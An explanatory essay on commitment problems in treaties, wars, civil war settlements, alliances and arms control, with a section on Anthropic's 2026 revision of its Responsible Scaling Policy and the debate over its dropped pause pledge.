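Countries have no ruler above them and can't build trust by sitting in a room together. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 nevertheless got them to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each country was tempted to let others stop first, because it would save money by continuing to use CFCs while the whole world shared the damage from its emissions. Factories might also move to countries outside the agreement, which would undo much of what the members achieved.

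The treaty dealt with both problems through trade. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them and to ban their imports of products containing CFCs. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for every country that has joined. It will stay out while there are fewer than 30 members and join once there are more. For such countries the trade measures turned something like a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a stag hunt. The treaty was also conditional, taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

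Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and had less money to repair it. They received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional costs of switching. The fund has since spent several billion dollars. A country that broke the rules could lose this funding and, as a last resort, the other members could treat it as a non-member in trade.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have preferred to help countries that miss their targets. Countries report their own production and consumption, and a committee takes up missed targets. When Russia could not end CFC production by the 1996 deadline, the other members agreed to a later date and restricted its CFC exports, and international funds paid to close its factories. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty, and countries have now eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting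 substances it controls.

It is unclear how much of this the trade measures achieved. Almost everyone joined, so members had little occasion to use them. That could mean the threat worked or that nobody needed it. The costs were also low. Chemical companies found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, and the large producers could expect to sell them. In 1988 the United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion over the long term and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone, so it hardly needed a binding commitment from other countries before acting.

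This makes the protocol a poor guide to agreements that ask countries to give up something valuable, such as cheap energy or a military advantage. But it does suggest that the countries with the strongest reasons to join a treaty can bring in those with weaker reasons by making it expensive to stay out.

The Montreal Protocol's weak point was that countries reported on themselves. In the 1990s smugglers sold large quantities of CFCs in the United States, where taxes and the coming ban had raised the price. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A second team traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently using it illegally to make foam. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions fell back within about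 two years.

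## Commitments between enemies and rivals: wars, peace settlements and alliances

Members of the Montreal Protocol could punish an outsider by refusing to trade with it, and nobody expected a broken promise to destroy them. Governments and armed groups that fear each other are in a worse position, because the side that breaks a promise may destroy the side that would have punished it.

### July 1914

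In Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary's leaders blamed Serbia and decided to crush it. In early July Germany promised to support them, although Russia was likely to defend Serbia and France was Russia's ally. By 4 August all these countries and Britain were at war. More than eight million soldiers died, and the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies all fell.

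German leaders feared Russia's rising power. Russia had a much larger population than Germany and a fast-growing economy. A new programme was due to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. According to the German foreign minister's later account, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that he did not know how Germany would cope in two or three years. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, conceded near the end of the war that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war.

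This closely resembles the shifting-power problem from the first section. Russia could have promised in 1914 to be moderate in 1917, but by then nobody could have enforced the promise.

Military plans added a reason to hurry. Armies mobilised by calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail, on timetables that staff officers had worked out years before. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, so it planned to send most of its army west and defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces. Each day that Russia mobilised before Germany did left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, so while other armies could mobilise and wait, Germany could hardly mobilise without starting a war.

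Russia's generals faced a similar problem. Mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany, so they pressed the Tsar to mobilise against both. He gave the order on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and gave it again the next day. Germany then gave Russia twelve hours to stop, and declared war on 1 August.

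The telegraph let governments exchange messages within hours, but a government could not always agree on its answer that quickly. On the morning of 28 July Wilhelm read Serbia's conciliatory reply to an Austrian ultimatum and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then negotiate. Bethmann sent Vienna an altered version that night. By then Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia by telegram. Two days later Bethmann was urging Vienna to accept mediation and Moltke was urging it to mobilise against Russia at once. The Austrian foreign minister reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin.

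The telegraph also made very short deadlines possible. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, which left the other powers little time to intervene. But the same governments had used the same telegraph lines during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 and avoided a general war, so the telegraph can at most explain why the 1914 crisis was harder to stop.

### How far the commitment problem explains 1914

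Historians widely accept that German leaders feared Russia's growth, but disagree about how much that fear explains the outbreak of war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland goes furthest in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that German leaders wanted a major war before Russia overtook them. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), put more weight on German ambition and saw the war as a bid for world power. If Fischer is right, a binding Russian promise of restraint would not have satisfied Germany.

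In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark spreads responsibility for the First World War among several governments, each of which misjudged what the others would do. His account explains why the crisis began in Vienna, and why it came in 1914, better than Germany's fear of Russia does. Germany had much the same fear in 1912 and 1913, when it mostly advised Austria-Hungary to hold back.

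Russia's behaviour is also hard to explain as a commitment problem. A country that expects to be much stronger in three years should give way now and wait. Jack Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) discusses the paradox that several rival powers all thought 1914 a better year for war than a later one. They cannot all have been declining relative to each other, so some must have been wrong or cared about something besides relative power. For example, Russia's leaders feared losing their standing in the Balkans if they abandoned Serbia.

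In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg questions whether the timetables took control away from politicians. He argues that leaders understood that general mobilisation would probably lead to war, and ordered it anyway. The timetables shortened the time for negotiation, but leaders who wanted above all to avoid war could have waited longer before ordering mobilisation.

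Private information played some part, most clearly over Britain. German leaders hoped that Britain would stay neutral, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did not clearly warn them otherwise until 29 July. Bethmann responded that night by trying to restrain Austria-Hungary, so an earlier warning might have helped. But Grey could not have told Germany whether Britain would fight, because his cabinet had not yet decided. He also worried that a firm promise of support would encourage France and Russia to take risks.

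The commitment problem seems to explain best why Germany accepted a high risk of war with Russia. It explains much less about Austria-Hungary's decision to attack Serbia, which Austria-Hungary would probably have made even if Russia's power had stayed constant.

### Why civil wars rarely end in a deal

When two countries make peace, each keeps its army, but the two sides in a civil war usually have to merge or disband theirs, since a united country has only one. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that this is why enemies in civil wars so rarely settle. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars.

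Suppose that fighting on is worth 30 to a group of rebels and a peace that holds is worth 50. Once they disarm, however, the government can destroy them, which would leave them with 0. They should disarm only if they think the government is more than 60 percent likely to keep its word. At 50 percent, peace is worth only 25 to them. A foreign army that would stop half of all betrayals raises the chance that the peace holds to 75 percent and the value of peace to 37.5, so the rebels sign.

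Disarming in small steps does not solve this problem, because an enemy who plans to cheat can wait until the other side is too weak to defend itself. New courts and a new police force do not help much either, because they are untested and run by former enemies.

Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them. In six of those 17 wars, a foreign power guaranteed the safety of both sides, and all six ended in a successful settlement. Of the 11 without a guarantee, only two did. Walter counted a settlement as successful only if both sides had bargained over it, it left the opposition intact, and it ended the war for at least five years.

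The guarantees varied greatly. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor gave little more than his word. Britain sent about 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Zimbabwe in 1979, and Syria sent 30,000 to Lebanon in 1976. Settlements with weaker guarantees had more detailed agreements on sharing power. In Sudan, for instance, northerners and southerners each supplied half of the army in the south.

The combatants' own priorities support Walter's explanation. Robert Mugabe, a leader of the Zimbabwean rebels, said he would rather have the rebels control the army and give the white leader Ian Smith every seat in parliament than have a majority in parliament and let Smith control the army. In many negotiations the two sides settled political and economic questions first and left security until last.

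The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantor, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, were unusual because the rival parties had no organized armies to disband. They relied on fighters or generals whose loyalty they could buy, so neither side had to go through a period when the other could easily destroy it.

### Did the guarantors choose the easy cases?

All six settlements with guarantees succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without them. This difference is very unlikely to be luck: if guarantees had nothing to do with success, the chance that all six would be among the eight successful settlements would be about 1 in 440. But foreign governments may prefer to guarantee agreements that would have held anyway.

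Walter tested for this by looking only at the 17 wars with talks, and the link remained strong. That test is not quite enough, because governments could still have picked the most promising of the 17. Individual wars provide more convincing evidence. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed on a new army and on sharing power, but Britain and Canada refused to join a peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, the parties formed a joint government, but an African peacekeeping force did not arrive on time, and the government collapsed within months.

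The count also has a weakness in its treatment of Chad. Walter's tables class the war as one without a guarantee, although three countries were supposed to supply troops. If it counted as a guarantee that failed, the success rate would be six out of seven with a guarantee and two out of ten without. The difference would still be large, but guarantees would no longer have a perfect record. Deciding afterwards that a guarantee was not real also makes the theory harder to disprove.

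Some of the successes are also debatable. Historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, so the settlement of 1976 hardly ended it, and Syrian troops stayed until 2005. The agreement in Sudan passed the five-year test, but the emperor who had guaranteed it lost his throne in 1974. It collapsed in 1983, after 11 years, when the government took away the south's autonomy.

*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's war, which ended in 1992, outside Walter's period, is a difficult case for the theory. The United Nations sent observers and police who could report violations but could not have defeated either side, and the peace held. Outsiders may therefore help by watching and making the parties less afraid, even if they cannot force anyone to comply.

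Walter does not claim that a guarantee can end a war that the combatants want to continue. A guarantor needs its own reason to stay involved, enough force to punish a breach, and a visible sign that it will use that force. It does not have to be neutral. In Laos and Vietnam, where foreign troops left after the parties had signed, fighting soon resumed.

### Which ceasefire terms last

Virginia Page Fortna studied how long peace lasted after interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. These enemies kept their armies, so they could protect themselves in ways that the two sides in a civil war cannot. Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, particularly those with demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers, or joint commissions to settle disputes.

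Each of these measures deals with a different danger. A demilitarised zone, such as the strip about four kilometres wide that has separated North and South Korea since 1953, makes a surprise attack harder. A guarantor gives an attacker more to lose. A joint commission guards more against error and suspicion than against deliberate cheating. The two sides can use it to discuss incidents that neither ordered, which makes an accident less likely to restart the war.

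Fortna found that strong agreements were still linked to peace after allowing for other influences, including how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong each side was. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that enemies write strong agreements when peace is already likely and that the terms themselves do nothing. Countries also tended to put more effort into agreements where peace was harder to keep, so a comparison that ignores the other influences may understate how much the terms helped.

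Three earlier studies reviewed in Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work* reached different conclusions about peacekeeping after civil wars. One found that peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present, one found no significant effect, and one found that only some kinds of peacekeeping help. Fortna herself found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, and that peace still lasts longer where they go. This supports Walter's view that outsiders matter, but it doesn't show that they must threaten force.

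### How often allies keep their promises

An alliance is a conditional commitment. Usually a country promises to fight if somebody attacks its ally, though some alliances only require it to stay neutral or not to attack its partner. When war comes, keeping the promise may harm a country much more than breaking it, and no court can make the country fight.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) estimates that countries fulfil their alliance commitments in war about 75 percent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) puts the figure at 50 percent.

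Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the years they cover. Leeds's estimate covers wars between 1816 and 1944, while Berkemeier and Fuhrmann continue to 2003. They found that countries kept 66 percent of their commitments before 1945, but only 22 percent afterwards. Their revised data for the earlier period therefore account for about 9 points of the 25-point difference, and the later wars account for the other 16.

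They also found that the rate depends on the type of promise. Countries kept 78 percent of promises to stay neutral and 74 percent of promises to join an attack, but only 41 percent of promises to defend an ally and 37 percent of promises not to attack one. Staying neutral is often what a country would have done anyway. Countries that plan an attack together usually expect to fight soon, so their interests have less time to change. A country may have to defend an ally decades after promising to, under a government that did not make the promise.

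Estimates of reliability also depend on how it is defined. An older estimate by Alan Sabrosky was only 27 percent, largely because he measured whether allies had fought on the same side. Leeds and colleagues checked what each treaty required. In 1914, for example, Italy did not join its allies Germany and Austria-Hungary. Its treaty required help only if they were attacked without provocation, so Italy had a good argument that it had broken no promise. It had no such argument in 1915, when it attacked Austria-Hungary.

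None of these figures measures how likely an average alliance is to hold, because attackers look for weak ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 alliances are reliable, and attackers can mostly tell which. They attack a member of each of the 10 unreliable alliances and, by mistake, a member of each of 5 reliable ones. Only 5 of the 15 alliances tested, or 33 percent, will hold, although 90 percent of all the alliances would have held if attacked. The low rate since 1945 may partly reflect this, since attackers have rarely tested the strongest alliances.

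Selection can also make countries look more reliable than they are. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies seem to be better allies mainly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where they are seldom called on to honour their commitments and so seldom break them. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, notes that recent studies generally report low rates of fulfilment for alliance commitments.

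A country can break a promise that it made honestly. Leeds links many breaches to changes since the alliance began, such as a shift in power or a new form of government. An alliance commits a country only as long as abandoning its ally would do it more harm than fighting, including the harm to its reputation, and that can change after the members sign.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with what Polskie Radio (2025) describes as the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and wanted a security guarantee in return. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), a guarantee would have amounted to an alliance, which none of the other signatories was willing to offer, so they gave "assurances" instead.

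Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, on 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States made five commitments:

- They would "respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine".
- They would not threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter.
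- They would not use economic pressure to make Ukraine serve their interests.
- They would seek immediate action by the Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
- They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power.

All four countries also promised that they "will consult" if a question arose about these commitments. The text did not require anyone to defend Ukraine, send it weapons or punish a country that attacked it. The promise to go to the Security Council was of little use against Russia, which can veto the council's decisions.

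In early 2014, after protests had driven Ukraine's president from power, Russian forces took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March. Russia also supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations it was entitled to under the memorandum. British and American ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister stayed away. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state and that Russia had signed nothing with it. That October, Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations, almost twenty years after signing it.

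By the time Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, it had plainly broken its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force. It is much harder to show that Britain and the United States broke theirs. They imposed sanctions on Russia and, especially after 2022, sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. This was more than the memorandum required, but they chose how much to help and when to stop.

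Ukraine gave up nuclear warheads it could not easily get back in exchange for open-ended promises about how other states would behave. The last warheads had gone to Russia by 1996, and Ukraine then had nothing left to withhold if a signatory broke its word. Finland had refused to give up its islands in 1939 partly because it feared being in that position.

Ukraine may still have been right to give up the weapons. It would have needed years to gain full control of them and would have faced pressure from both Russia and the United States, while giving them up brought aid and better relations with the West. A stronger promise was not available, because no country willing to make one had enough reason to keep it.

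### A company's promise to stop

AI companies also make promises that no higher authority enforces. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

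On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that no longer includes the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

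Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Tests could no longer show that the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon was low, but they did not show that it was high either. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation, and to security requirements that it might not be able to meet without a government's help.

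Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day. He argues that rigid promises can force a company to spend effort on measures that turn out to do little for safety. He also writes that he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, though it is usually described as one. He objects to a company pausing alone because this would probably fail to make others stop and might look like a false alarm.

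The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anybody else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's essay recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, welcomed the greater openness about risk but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits gradually talks itself into accepting more danger.

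Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the old text that it might do so if competitors did not follow similar rules. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitment was stronger. The pledge was never a binding commitment in the sense used in the first section, because Anthropic's own board could change it and the main penalty for doing so was damage to the company's reputation. If employees described it as binding, outsiders had good reason to feel misled, even though the written policy allowed the change.

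The old policy still had some effect. By Anthropic's account, it pushed the company to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But a company could manage those measures on its own, while the promise to pause would have been much harder to keep.

The commitments that replaced it depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have adopted strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards, and delay if necessary.

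This is closer to what works in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who promises to cooperate unconditionally gives the other a reason to defect. But someone has to find out what the competitors are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgment. The new policy provides for outside reviews, but no outsider can enforce the commitments, and the company can revise them too.

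### Which failures a binding commitment could have prevented

Some of these parties would have made a better deal if they could have bound themselves. The clearest examples are Uganda and Chad, where the two sides had agreed on how to share power but could not safely disarm. Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 is a partial example. A believable limit on Russia's future strength would have weakened Moltke's case for fighting early, but it would not have satisfied Germans who wanted to dominate Europe.

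Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia looks more like the result of a wish to fight. Its leaders did not want a compromise and wrote an ultimatum that they expected Serbia to reject. Similarly, Russia could have kept its promises to Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 but chose to break them. A device that bound Russia in 1994 would have prevented this, but a government that wants to remain free to attack has no reason to accept one.

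Britain and the United States kept the promises they had made to Ukraine. They were unwilling to take on a duty to defend it, and a better way of making promises credible would not have changed that. Similarly, many alliances fail because a government's interests have changed since it signed. Stronger penalties would hold more of these alliances together, but they would also discourage countries from joining.

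Private information and error explain some of the rest. Germany misjudged Britain, and Berlin sent Vienna contradictory advice. Anthropic's uncertainty about its own models was a different problem, since nobody was hiding information. The company had tied its promise to danger thresholds, but its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed them.

The largest uncertainty concerns the 24 civil wars in Walter's study in which the two sides never held serious talks. Some combatants may have avoided talks because they knew they could not trust any agreement, which would make the commitment problem even more important than it appears from the talks that failed. Others probably expected to win, and in some of those wars both sides may have.

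## What monitoring and communication technology changed

Peacekeepers and demilitarised zones help keep the peace partly because they make breaches of an agreement easier to see. Since 1960 governments have become able to watch each other much better and exchange messages faster, and billions of people have acquired mobile phones. These technologies can expose a breach, reveal how strong each side is, and help groups organise, sometimes for violence. Exposing breaches usually makes an agreement easier to keep, but the other two effects can make it harder.

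### What satellites revealed

In the late 1950s the United States did not know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production, and some American forecasts were in the hundreds. In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all earlier spy flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that American and Soviet satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War.

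Satellites thus reduced private information, one of Fearon's causes of war. But they also exposed Soviet weakness, and in October 1961 the American government announced that it knew its own forces were far stronger. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and historians often count wanting to offset this weakness among his motives. If so, better information corrected one dangerous error but also gave the weaker side a reason to take a new risk.

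Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested whether satellites made serious conflict rarer. They studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and looked at military disputes that caused many deaths. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. ("Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is large.)

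Early and Gartzke argue that satellites make surprise attacks harder, and doubt that Japan could rely on surprise today as it did at Pearl Harbor in 1941. That explains why a target's satellites would discourage an attack, but it explains less well why an attacker's would, since they also show the attacker where to strike. Perhaps an attacker that sees more is less likely to overestimate its chances of winning. But the early owners of satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and later China, also had nuclear weapons, which gave them and their enemies another reason for caution. The study is therefore better evidence that satellites are correlated with peace than that they cause it.

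Early and Gartzke expected commercial satellites to make major conventional wars rarer still. Less than a year later Russia invaded Ukraine, although commercial images had shown its troops gathering for months. 360info points out that evening news viewers could learn more about Russian deployments than many heads of state could have known in earlier wars. The warning helped Ukraine move aircraft and air defences out of danger, but it couldn't stop an attacker who expected to win without surprise. One war doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows that being seen does not always deter an attacker.

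### Why governments limited launchers and not warheads

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of strategic missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors either. By 1972 the two governments had agreed to limit missile launchers in SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the change to satellites, which let each side check the other without entering its territory.

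What satellites could detect also determined what SALT I covered. A government can store a missile in a shed, but it cannot easily hide the digging of an underground silo or the building of a submarine with launch tubes, so the agreement limited silos and tubes. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the satellites needed to detect, and breaking either promise would have warned the other side.

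Satellite images showed how many silos each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. A side limited to 1,000 silos, for example, could replace its single-warhead missiles with three-warhead missiles and go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000, while the images still showed 1,000 silos. Both sides did something like this, and by the mid-1980s they had more than twice as many strategic warheads between them as in 1972.

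Later negotiators found a partial solution in flight tests, which the other side could follow by radar. The two sides signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it. Under the treaty, if a government had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. This made a limit possible without anyone looking inside a missile, but it counted the most warheads a missile might carry rather than the number it did carry.

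Satellites made these agreements possible, but governments also needed a reason to want them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought fewer weapons, a more stable balance, and an advantage over the Soviet Union through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared these challenges could lead them into war.

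### When inspection helps the other side attack

Inspectors can often check what satellites cannot, and Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so rarely let them in. Arms races are as puzzling as wars, because both sides could save the money they spend on arms and keep the same relative strength. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government that wants to remove this fear can let the other side inspect.

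An inspection good enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting side how to win a war. Suppose country A is monitoring whether country B keeps an agreement. B would gain 30 points by cheating if A missed it, and lose 20 if A caught it, so B will comply only if A's chance of catching it is above 60 percent. A's satellites alone give it a 20 percent chance, so A also needs inspectors.

Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to A, while attacking B is worth 40 as long as A has only its satellites. If every extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 2 to the value of an attack, an attack is worth 48 at a detection rate of 60 percent. Inspections that raise the rate slightly above 60 percent will then deter B from cheating without tempting A to attack. But if every extra 10 points adds 5, A prefers to attack once the rate passes 40 percent, which is too low to deter B. No level of inspection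 works in that case, and B will refuse the inspectors even if it has nothing to hide.

This is another commitment problem, because A cannot promise to ignore what it learns. (Conditional disclosure between computer programs avoids it by binding the reader first, while inspecting an AI's code can bring it back.)

Coe and Vaynman also argue that when inspections reveal nothing useful for an attack, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see the other side's breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. This argument holds only if the state does respond as soon as it sees the breach, which governments often fail to do.

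Iraq is their clearest example of inspections that threatened the inspected side. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of a security service that hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams, so Saddam had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn. American leaders took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons.

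Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about inspections is more convincing than their claim about the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited palaces and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding active programmes, and the United States invaded the following March anyway. Some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, so better monitoring could not have satisfied them.

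### Two treaties without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked fairly well without inspectors. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the number, size and guns of their battleships. Coe and Vaynman point out that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it could fight, and rivals would have time to build their own. A spy could not tell whether a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but the British Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered.

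The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they did in defeated Germany after 1918. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany. Inspections would have weakened an ally's trust as well as informing an enemy.

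Good monitoring let governments keep the naval treaty while they wanted it, but it could not keep Japan willing to stay. Countries still competed in cruisers, and some built them heavier than the treaty allowed. The British found that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the limit when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, but by then the whole system was collapsing. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

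The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors either, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. Satellite photographs of the buildings could not show whether a plant made vaccines or weapons.

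In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but some leading American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The outside world learned much more after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and in 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The largest breach of the treaty had gone on for nearly twenty years without decisive proof or punishment.

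The convention does not contradict Coe and Vaynman, even though governments signed it without being able to check compliance. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones, so it sacrificed little by signing. The treaty did not restrain the country that wanted the weapons, and those it did bind were willing to comply anyway.

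Inspections might have helped, but they carried the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. Work on defences against a disease can look much like work on spreading it, and an inspector who sees the defences may learn how to get round them. The United States later opposed adding routine inspections to the treaty, partly to protect its own defensive research.

### How inspectors got into missile factories

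The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce this risk. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, sometimes at night, so satellites could not count them reliably.

American negotiators at first demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. The Soviet Union objected that the inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. When agreement began to look possible, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

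The negotiators solved part of the problem with an X-ray scanner. A Soviet factory made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, but the two missiles' second stages had different dimensions. American inspectors at the factory gate used the scanner to measure the second stage inside its closed container. They could tell whether the missile was the banned type without seeing how the permitted one worked. Some cheating might still have escaped them, but both sides thought the chance of detection was high enough.

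By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The scanner probably wasn't the only reason they agreed to inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to end the arms race. His political advisers also concluded that the army opposed inspections mainly to hide its disorder, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. It is hard to say how far the scanner persuaded Soviet leaders and how far improved relations made them willing to accept it.

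The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After five more years of argument the United States withdrew from the treaty.

### The end of New START

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, relied on both satellites and inspectors. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two countries exchanged lists of their weapons, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads under covers that hid their design. Inspections therefore revealed some of what satellites missed, although the treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

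Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the Biden administration extended the treaty for five years without conditions in early 2021. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. This may have been an excuse, but Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts exactly this objection from a government whose bases are under attack.

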